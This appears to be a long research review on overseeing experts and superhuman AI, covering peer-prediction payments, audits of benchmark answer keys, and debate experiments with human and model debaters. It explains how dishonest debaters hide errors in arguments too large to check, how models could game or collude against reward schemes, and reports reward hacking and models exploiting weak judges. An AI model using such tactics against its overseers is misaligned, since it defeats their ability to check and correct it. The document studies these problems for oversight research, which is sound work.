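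In the first round, the agent corrected the specialists on 22.4% of the gold items. On another 13.3%, the specialists had been right and rejected the agent's mistaken argument, and on only 2.8% did the agent mislead them. So when the agent argued against a correct label, the specialists kept it about five times out of six, which is reassuring. But on 11.2% of the items, the agent and the specialist both started with the wrong answer, and none of these were corrected. The procedure sends only disagreements back to the specialist, who therefore has no reason to review an error that both make.

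No group rechecked its own work without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The auditors were also experts, and a non-expert researcher is in a weaker position because people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment who researched an AI's answers online became more confident even when the answers were wrong.

Written reasons help an overseer only if sound arguments are easier to recognize than correct answers and usually more persuasive than unsound arguments. Both conditions may hold for a superhuman model on some tasks. A model could break a long argument into steps that people can check, or two models could debate so that each exposes the other's weak points. But a correct reason might depend on unpublished facts or on a pattern across millions of patients. The researcher couldn't follow it and might well prefer a wrong explanation that she understood.

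### Paying for honesty without an answer key

The methods above are meant to test whether the cardiologist's work is good. Economists and computer scientists have also designed payments that make honest work the most profitable choice, even though the person paying never learns the right answer. They call this *peer prediction* because each person's pay depends on how well their answers match or predict someone else's.

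The simplest such rule pays two cardiologists whenever they agree, but both could then earn the maximum by always choosing A. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule that pays people for agreeing on the same question and subtracts the rate at which their answers to *different* questions would agree. Always choosing A then earns nothing, because the cardiologists would agree just as often on different questions.

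The table shows the average payment per question, assuming that A and B are each correct half the time and that perfect agreement with no penalty would pay $1.

| What the two cardiologists do | Agree on the same question | Agree across different questions | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work honestly, each right 85% of the time, errors independent | 74.5% | 50% | $0.245 |
| Both guess | 50% | 50% | $0 |
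| Both always choose A | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Both paste in the same chatbot's answers | 100% | 50% | $0.50 |

The scheme also rewards extra effort. If one doctor studies harder and is right 90% of the time while the other stays at 85%, they agree on 78% of shared questions and the payment rises to $0.28. The scheme uses no gold labels, which makes it attractive for work that the researcher can't grade.

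The last row shows the scheme's weakness. Two doctors who use the same chatbot earn about twice as much as two who do the work themselves, whether or not the chatbot is right. The scheme assumes that two people's answers have nothing in common except the truth. That may have been a fair approximation when people who didn't think about a question could only guess, but it is a poor one now that they can get an answer in seconds from one of a few widely used models.

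The scheme would reward a superhuman model for the wrong behavior. If the reward depends on matching a cardiologist, the model's best strategy is to predict what the cardiologist will say, including his mistakes. An honest answer would lower its reward whenever the model is right and the cardiologist is wrong. If the reward depends on matching another model, the two can score well by agreeing on anything that varies from question to question, such as which answer is longer.

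### What audits of expert-written tests found

Companies rarely publish their audits, so it is hard to say how well these checks work in commercial labeling. There is better evidence about the tests that researchers use to measure models, because outsiders can examine many of the questions and answers and publish what they find. Experts write these questions and answers for pay, prizes or credit, and the answers serve as gold labels.

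GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions that researchers have proposed for oversight experiments, went through an unusually careful review before its release, in which other experts in the same field tried to answer each question. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these experts, who had or were pursuing PhDs in the field, agreed with the question writers 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for mistakes that the experts acknowledged in retrospect.

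The remaining 26% is hard to interpret. Some of those questions may have had wrong or ambiguous answers, and on others the second expert may have erred without realizing it. Someone who saw only that two physicists disagreed could not tell which had happened, and could not look up the answer either. Skilled people from outside the field, who spent over 30 minutes on average on each question with unrestricted access to the web, scored 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

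GPQA's harder Diamond subset contains the 198 of its 448 questions on which both experts agreed with the writer and most non-experts were wrong. This filter removes many bad questions, but not ones on which all three experts made the same mistake. By September 2026 the highest score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results was 95.45%, and the company had stopped testing new models on it. The best model's answers differed from the answer key on about nine questions. Those would be the natural place to look for errors in the key, though only a specialist could say whether the model or the key was wrong.

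*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 difficult questions that nearly a thousand academics and other experts contributed. Experts reviewed a question only after several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. They relied more on reading the questions than on answering them, and they didn't have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Because the questions were meant to be among the hardest anyone could write, many answers must have gone unchecked.

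Requiring the models to fail also raised the share of faulty questions, since a model can fail a question because it is hard or because the official answer is wrong. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong official answers, which the models never match, and that the models correctly answer 80% of the rest. The requirement then removes 80% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. The effect gets stronger as models improve, and it will occur in any labeling project that pays experts for questions a model can't answer.

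In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it combined human review with AI analysis and concluded that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

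Phan and colleagues' own estimate was that experts disagreed with the official answers at a rate of 15.4% overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25%, not far from FutureHouse's figure, if a single dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. Much of the apparent dispute about the test's quality may therefore depend on how many experts have to object. Phan and colleagues also ran a bug bounty, had students audit questions, and started HLE-Rolling, a version they could keep revising.

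Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation separately, several models tried each question eight times, and internal experts weighed the results. Where they found a problem that seemed fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and the internal experts chose or combined them. The outcome was as follows:

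| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Many revisions corrected a symbol, the formatting or the explanation and left the answer alone, so this result doesn't show that nearly half the answers were wrong. Explanations were the worst part. Among the questions that weren't accepted at once, about half had a fully valid answer, but more had an invalid explanation than a valid one. An expert can evidently reach the right answer and justify it badly, which complicates any audit that relies on written reasons.

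One correction shows how much judgment was involved. The question concerned speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. It asked how often the model should accept the draft if the same model plays both parts. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 100% because they took the question to be about the algorithm, not the hardware. They are probably right about what the question should test, but an engineer who had watched a real system reject its own drafts could reasonably defend the original answer.

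Models scored much higher on the corrected test. On questions where the wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 20% to 50%. Many of the answers originally marked wrong had been better than the official ones. Training a model on the original versions would have taught it to replace correct answers with incorrect ones. But models' answers were part of the evidence for the revisions, and a revision that wrongly sided with the models would also have raised their scores. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors, so there is no sign that the process favored it.

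The 689 uncertain questions may be the most relevant to scalable oversight, because two teams of experts with several good models couldn't settle them, even though a human expert had written each one and presumably could answer it. The reviewers could usually decide whether a suspect answer was right in mathematics and in biology and medicine, but they left most of the suspect answers in engineering, physics and the humanities as uncertain. For each uncertain question, they noted what kind of specialist might resolve it.

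### Who caught the errors

In these audits, models were very good at finding questions worth rechecking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on statistics exams, describes a simple version of such an audit. The researchers took every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and checked it against the original exam materials. They found two wrong official answers on a high school exam. The other questions they checked were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question.

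Models' answers can also help find errors that careful people have missed. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical patterns in many models' answers to choose which questions experts should inspect. The experts found invalid questions in two sets of school mathematics problems that other researchers had already reviewed and corrected. Some of the answer keys treated depreciation by a constant percentage as depreciation by a constant amount. Most AI researchers would have recognized that error at once, but they had no reason to read those questions rather than the thousands around them.

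Models were much worse at deciding who was right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity tests by flagging every question on which at least half the models chose the same unofficial answer. A version of GPT-5.4 with access to authoritative sources then examined 998 of these questions and found the official answer wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. In the rest, neither answer was correct or it couldn't tell. So even when at least half the models agreed on a different answer, the experts were right more than twice as often as the models. People then validated the results, which was feasible because a written source could settle many of the questions.

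The supervising researchers settled cases themselves mainly when they could consult a document or when the subject was school mathematics. For Humanity's Last Exam, other experts made most of the decisions. A researcher who audits expert labelers could do the same today by having models flag suspicious labels and paying specialists to examine them. With a superhuman model, she could still have models flag suspicious answers, but she would have no specialists who could reliably settle the hardest disputes.

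The flags also depend on models giving different answers from the experts. If developers train models on experts' answers, the models will learn some of the experts' mistakes and repeat them. An audit a year later might then flag fewer labels, making the data seem to have improved.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes an audit that reached the limit of the auditors' knowledge. It ranked more than 19,000 test questions by how suspicious the models' answers looked, and six of the 165 questions from GPQA Diamond scored above its natural cutoff. On these six, weak models had answered almost at random, while stronger models had converged on an answer that differed from the official one. The researchers had already decided to treat every official GPQA answer as correct because non-experts couldn't reliably judge them, and they suggested that the strong models had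 chosen wrong options designed to look plausible. That may be true, but errors in the answer key would have produced the same pattern.

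## Experiments in which people stand in for the AI

A developer audits its experts to get better data, and anything it learns about overseeing AI is a by-product. Some researchers have run experiments specifically to learn about overseeing AI. They have people play an AI that knows more than its overseer, tell some of them to lie, and count how often the overseer finds the truth. Most of these all-human experiments have tested *debate*, in which two experts or models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either.

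### Replacing models with people

Debate began as a method for training AI that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue about a question, a person picks the winner, and the training procedure rewards the copy that won. If refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, the model should learn that honest arguments win. The result also depends heavily on the judge. A judge who recognizes good arguments may reach answers she couldn't have found alone, but one who prefers arguments that confirm her prejudices will train the models to make them.

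No model could yet hold such a debate in ordinary language, so in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, proposed that people play all three parts in the meantime. Researchers who study how people use computers had long run similar experiments in which a hidden person plays the machine, but here nobody would hide that people were playing the machines. Irving and Askell wanted each experiment to establish whether the *winning* strategy is honest. This is harder than showing that honest debaters usually win, because their opponents may simply have never practiced lying.

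They listed nine properties of a good task, the last two desirable rather than necessary:

1. The experimenters know the correct answer, so they can tell whether the judge was right.
2. The wrong answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't already know the right one.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A complete argument for the right answer is too long to fit into the debate.
5. The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw.
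6. Nothing in the debaters' manner, such as tone of voice or slow replies, gives the liar away.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for meaningful statistics.
8. The task brings out a known human bias.
9. The task resembles real questions in science, ethics or another field where people might want an AI's advice.

Some of these conflict with each other. Realistic questions require experts, who are scarce and, except perhaps in law, politics and philosophy, have little practice in arguing for claims they believe are false.

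An artificial task can meet most of the requirements listed. In one that Irving and Askell tried, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. The debaters argued about the picture and drew rectangles to show where they claimed to see features such as an ear. At the end each could reveal a single pixel, which was the only thing they couldn't lie about. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could settle it. But the judge could also expose the liar without relying on the debate, by giving both sides 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. Someone inventing a cat would find this harder than someone looking at a dog. A model might lie fluently at any speed, so catching a person this way wouldn't be evidence that debate works on models.

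Irving and Askell also describe informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science. One was about whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and so believed the liar. The misunderstanding would have been easy to correct, but the judge had said so little that the honest debater never noticed it.

In another debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how quickly a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". The honest debater said the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the liar claimed to have a fast algorithm. Each could quote one genuine sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they wrote could be false. The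 honest debater quoted the rule that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1, then argued that the liar's algorithm broke it after a single step. Irving and Askell showed the transcript to several more people, and every judge identified the liar.

The researchers didn't offer this as real data. The debates differed in subject as well as in rules, so the judge's questions may not have caused the different outcomes. The answer treated as correct was the one both debaters privately believed. No one had a proof of it, so it was a gold label rather than ground truth.

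### Arguments too large to check

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 trying to make debate reliable. *Writeup* explains why they thought human experts could teach them something about AI. Paying a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and incorrect answers. A reward based on human approval would have the same effect on an AI that knew more physics than anyone. A method that got honest answers from the physicist might therefore work on the AI, and if no method worked on the physicist, the AI would probably be hard to train too.

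They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They had also tried giving the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read, but they preferred physics because the concepts themselves confuse people. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

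The early debates fell well short of that. Workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rushed through the transcripts. Better judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate were still unreliable. Liars ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. When the team made debaters concentrate on one claim at a time, liars exploited ambiguous words instead. In a puzzle about a melting iceberg, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air inside it. A liar could argue that the iceberg's displacement increases, which is true of the ice alone, and conclude that the water must overflow, which follows only if the ice and air together displace more.

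Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination. Each debater could question a copy of the opponent that knew only what had happened up to an earlier point in the debate. A liar had to define "the iceberg" before knowing which definition would be convenient, and so couldn't switch definitions later. People can't be copied, so the human version relied on replaying parts of the debate in good faith. The researchers also devised a version with teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room, but hadn't tested it when they wrote.

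The researchers could not solve a further problem. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that no one can find. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes had run into an example while playing both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe squirts farther than the other. The honest side was confident this was wrong, because a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but couldn't say where the argument failed.

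This is hard to fix because a long argument can contain a single false claim among many true ones. Suppose the liar supports an answer with two claims, supports each of those with two more, and continues for ten levels. The bottom level then has 1,024 claims, one of which is false. The honest debater can challenge only one branch at each level and has to guess which, so the chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the judge examines a true claim, just as she would if the whole argument were sound.

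The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments are often long too. If an honest argument has 30 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, she should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favor the honest side, and they thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

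The liar also doesn't need any special insight. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the liar picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the liar either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false premises to support almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano gave worked examples of such arguments but no figures for how often they fooled judges. The examples are reasonable evidence that such arguments exist, since the pair could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. They are weaker evidence that liars would rely on these arguments because, as Barnes and Christiano acknowledged, liars in free-form debates already had simpler tricks, such as ambiguity and changing the subject.

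Their explanation also applies to honest experts. They thought experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more things than they could prove step by step to a layperson. A cardiologist's confidence about the man with the stent might rest on hundreds of similar patients. If the researcher accepts only labels whose reasons she can verify, she will throw out some of the cardiologist's best labels.

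In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version called prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that a debater gains no advantage by lying under these rules. But an honest debater is guaranteed to do well only if the conclusion would still hold if those estimates were slightly off. This condition favors conclusions supported by several independent pieces of evidence and rules out arguments in which every step has to be right.

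### Debating a story the judge has not read

Later experiments mostly returned to hidden texts, which make it much easier to collect many results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies of short debates about QuALITY, the story comprehension test that Bowman and colleagues used in their sandwiching experiment. Debates had one turn in one study and two in the other. Neither kind made judges more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

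Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with the same test. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Only the debaters could read the science fiction story, not the judge. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. After every round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

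The comparison condition was *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from a single expert, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge saw as much text as in a debate.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.04). Some questions had doubtful answers, and Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would have scored only about 92.5%. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so judges weren't simply reading the story piece by piece.

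The judges' scores look less impressive. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the formula

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. One who was 90% confident would score about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, before the penalty for continuing. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so consultancy judges would, on average, have scored better by saying 50% and stopping at once. Even in debates, when judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

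Michael and colleagues also read the failures and classified their causes, often giving several for one case. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument. In a third, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could respond. The main problem in consultancies, found in 52% of the failures, was that a dishonest consultant withheld key evidence and the judge never extracted it.

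Michael and colleagues concluded from this that debate should improve and consultancy should get worse as debaters become more skilled. They may be right, but the percentages come from only about 25 failures of each kind, and better debaters would include better liars. The comparison also wasn't tightly controlled, because they began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months. The researchers ran extra checks to allow for this. The judges were also mostly experienced debaters, who may be better than the average AI researcher at noticing that someone has dodged a question.

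### Two games of chess

Chess is a different kind of test, because the overseer has to act on the advice and the game shows how well that went. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports a game in which a weak player, Alex, faced a somewhat stronger computer program. Alex had three advisors, all stronger than the program, and knew that some of them were lying. Zane was the honest advisor, and the other two were trying to make Alex lose.

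Alex won but trusted the wrong person, giving a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest advisor. That liar had spent most of the game giving good advice to build trust and ran out of time to betray it. The same liar once made up a danger to scare Alex away from what seemed to be the best move, but computer analysis later showed that the danger was real and the move would have been a serious mistake. Alex and the others also rejected a sound suggestion from Zane because it gave up material and looked suspicious.

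In *Deception Chess*, Alex, the player being advised, describes judging the suggested moves rather than the advisors' honesty. Alex found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to find the best one, treated agreement among all three advisors as a strong signal, and avoided anything that looked risky. This is a sensible way to use advice when you can't tell who is honest, but it also means rejecting excellent moves whose merit only an expert can see.

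Zane organized only one more game. A player who was new to chess, with advisors of about club-champion strength, lost after taking a liar's advice under time pressure. Afterwards, this player identified both liars correctly. The player in the first game had won despite misjudging the advisors. Two games can't establish much, but they show that an overseer who is better at catching liars doesn't always make better decisions.

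### When models took over the parts

Michael and colleagues also repeated their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the debater and consultant. Debate no longer had an advantage, as human judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 used less than half as many quotations as people did and often repeated them. It was also less convincing than human consultants when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 60% when the consultant was human.

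That result is now mostly of historical interest because the model was too weak for the role. A year later, in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got a better result, also with stories hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped both weaker models and people judge correctly, and the gains grew when Khan's team selected for more persuasive debaters. So the finding that debate beats consultancy when the judge can't see the text did carry over to AI debaters.

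In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge, a weak model, could read in full. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A debater who quotes a hidden story gives the judge facts she can't get any other way. If she already has the facts but can't work out what follows from them, the debater has to help her understand, which seems much harder.

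*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) helps to explain when debate can improve a weak model's judgments of a stronger model's work. In its experiments, a strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model acts as a critic. The critic can agree or disagree with the solution, so neither copy has to defend an answer it considers wrong. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition is the same procedure without the critic.

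Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro debating with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. In those three pairs, the judges' scores rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs.

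In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and its presence led the judge to do less checking of its own. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a researcher who reads a second cardiologist's opinion could easily start checking less too.

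A single criticism produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals changed very little. Parrish's failed short debates might have suggested the opposite, although arguing about a story is very different from arguing about a piece of code. Letting judges ask questions, which Irving and Askell had thought important, made no significant difference in Elasky and colleagues' preliminary tests with a model as judge.

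Carro and colleagues published the most direct recent test of human judges in October 2026. They recruited people online and had Claude Opus 4.5 play both debaters. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again.

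Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a separate group that read a consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Debate therefore helped people correct their mistakes. But with around 90 people in the debate group, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. No outside experts had checked the statements that Carro and colleagues treated as true.

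When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis.

Models were less consistent as judges of the same debates. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Models know far more than the participants did about topics like mirror life, so they had less to learn from a debate. The human results are probably not a reliable guide to how weaker models would perform if they replaced human judges to save money.

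None of these experiments trained a model on the judges' verdicts, which was the original purpose of debate. Carro and colleagues mention a few that did. In one, training debaters against a weaker judge improved their mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, from 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate did less *reward hacking* than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the scorer wanted. Experiments with people playing the AI could not have produced either result, because researchers can't put people through thousands of rounds of training to see what they learn.

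The human findings have therefore had mixed fortunes with models:

| Finding from all-human experiments | Result with models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Debate beats consultancy when the judge can't see the text | No difference with GPT-4 in 2023, but a gain in 2024 | Held, after an initial failure |
| Better debaters make debate more accurate | More persuasive models led to more accurate judges in 2024 | Held |
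| One or two turns are too few to help | One criticism gave nearly all the benefit on code and logic | Failed |
| Judges do better if they can ask questions | No significant effect in preliminary tests with model judges | Failed so far |
| A liar can hide an error in an argument too large to check | Theoretical work, but no direct test in the experiments above | Untested |
| A weak player can profit from advice without identifying the liars | Zane suggested using models but did not run the games | Untested |

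The finding about hidden errors would matter most for a superhuman model. Testing it would require questions on which the debaters know the answer but can't find every flaw in an argument against it. Neither QuALITY nor a programming contest was designed to provide such questions.

### How a labeler audit differs

In all the human debates, the judge knew that one side had been assigned to lie, but not which one. Each side was therefore equally likely to be right at the start, which makes the judge's accuracy easier to measure but is very unlike ordinary labeling. A researcher who hires a cardiologist expects most of the cardiologist's labels to be right, and may learn more by deferring to them than by holding a debate.

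Suppose his labels are right 85% of the time. The researcher pays a second doctor to argue against every label, and her verdicts are right 84% of the time, like those of the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates. If she replaced his labels with her verdicts, she would have spent a lot of money to make the data slightly worse. The debates could still help her decide where to look, though:

| Her verdict | Share of all labels | Labels that are right |
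|---|---|---|
| For the cardiologist | 74% | 97% |
| Against the cardiologist | 26% | 52% |

She could accept the first group and send the second to a third doctor. This assumes that she recognizes the truth equally well whichever doctor defends it, and that a figure from science fiction stories also holds for cardiology. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words, so for a thousand labels she would have to buy and read about a million words from doctors. She might do better to hold debates only where two labelers already disagree. Irving and Askell mention a similar experiment, in which pairs of people who had labeled the same item differently discussed it and could change their answers.

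The experimenters also had an answer key. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes. A researcher who sides with the wrong doctor is usually not corrected, so she could spend a year becoming more confident in a bad way of judging, such as favoring whoever cites more studies.

The knowledge gap was different too. A judge in the story experiments lacked a text that she could have read and understood in half an hour, and she could rely on every quotation as fact. The researcher can look up a genuine sentence from a guideline and still not know whether it applies to a man who takes two drugs and has an old stent. She is more like the judges in the physics debates, who could read everything and still misunderstood it, or the people who read about mirror life. Those experiments had less encouraging results, and the 84%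 comes from the experiment that least resembles an audit.

The procedure in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* would be easier to adapt. The cardiologist would give a label with his reasons, a second doctor would write one criticism or agree, and the researcher would decide. Nobody has to lie, and the cost is modest. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and that the judge will verify the criticism instead of accepting it on trust. The researcher can watch whether she verifies the criticisms she receives. To check whether the second doctor is better than she is at spotting wrong answers, she would need cases with known answers, including some hard enough for the cardiologist to get wrong.

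## The objection that hiring experts is a stopgap

A senior panel can grade the researcher's audit of the cardiologist only because its members are at least as good as the cardiologist. The objection is that this arrangement won't last. Once a model is better than the best cardiologists, a developer can't hire anyone whose label would correct it. The developer will then have spent years learning to manage a kind of worker it no longer needs.

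"Better than the best" could describe three different events, which need not happen at the same time:

| Threshold | What has happened | What it would mean for the man with the stent |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The model produces better work than experts do | He would do better on the model's advice than on a cardiologist's |
| Recognition | Experts can no longer tell the model's good work from its bad work | A cardiologist who reads two of the model's recommendations, one right and one wrong, can only guess between them |
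| Verification | No combination of experts and tools can tell them apart | A panel with medical records, the research literature and other models can only guess too |

These thresholds can be far apart, as they are in Go. Cotra noted that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the game, plays better moves than the top professionals, and probably plays some that they couldn't reliably recognize as good. The program has passed the production threshold, and probably the recognition threshold for single moves, but it will never pass the verification threshold, because anyone who knows the rules can see who won.

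### Better work than the experts produce

By late 2026, models had passed the production threshold for many kinds of short, clearly specified professional work. A year earlier they were roughly level with the experts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years' experience. Other professionals compared the models' work with the humans' without being told which was which, and rated the best model's work at least as good in 47.6% of cases. By December, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, a figure that probably also counts ties.

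Experts in law and academic research have since preferred AI work to their colleagues' work. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes an experiment in which 16 professors judged answers to students' questions about contract law. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons, even though one of the systems was the already dated Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*.

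King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 draft papers that a Harvard service had also sent to carefully chosen, well-paid reviewers. An AI judge from another company preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, and so did former journal editors, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers. They also cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, so the result may depend on the model and its instructions.

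Even Mercor, which makes its money from experts, has published a comparison in which a model outscored them. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that 12 licensed accountants averaged about 37% on four bookkeeping tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. However, the accountants were fairly junior, and the tasks, in which one overlooked number could ruin a score, rewarded close attention to instructions, which is what models are best at.

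*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested people nearer the top of their field, giving open-ended AI research problems to 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each person or model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. The study measured how much computing time each needed to reach a given score. If the best human attempt took 20 hours of computing time to reach a score and a model took 10, the model's multiplier would be 2.

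Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Only two people attempted some of the eight tasks, so "the best expert" means the best of a few people who accepted the job. Still, these are the people a developer would hire to check a model's research.

Models do worse on longer and messier work. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tested them on clinical tasks in a realistic medical records system. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single try, and fewer than a third consistently across three tries. Treatment planning, which includes questions like the one about the stent, was consistently the hardest type of task. Developers have released stronger models since that test in May, but models clearly don't reach the production threshold on every kind of task at once, even within medicine.

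### What the experts can still recognize

OpenAI's HealthBench shows one way experts can fall behind models while still being able to judge them. To build the test, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors working alone scored lowest, but they could improve the answers of September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors, and the doctors' edits no longer helped.

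Doctors still had something to teach the models. They could no longer improve a model's answer, but they could describe what a good answer should contain, and they had helped write the criteria on which the models' answers scored well. Those criteria give no credit for a correct point that no doctor thought of, so a high score shows that a model meets doctors' standards but not that it knows more medicine than they do. GPT-4.1 did the scoring, although its verdicts agreed with doctors' about as often as doctors' agreed with each other.

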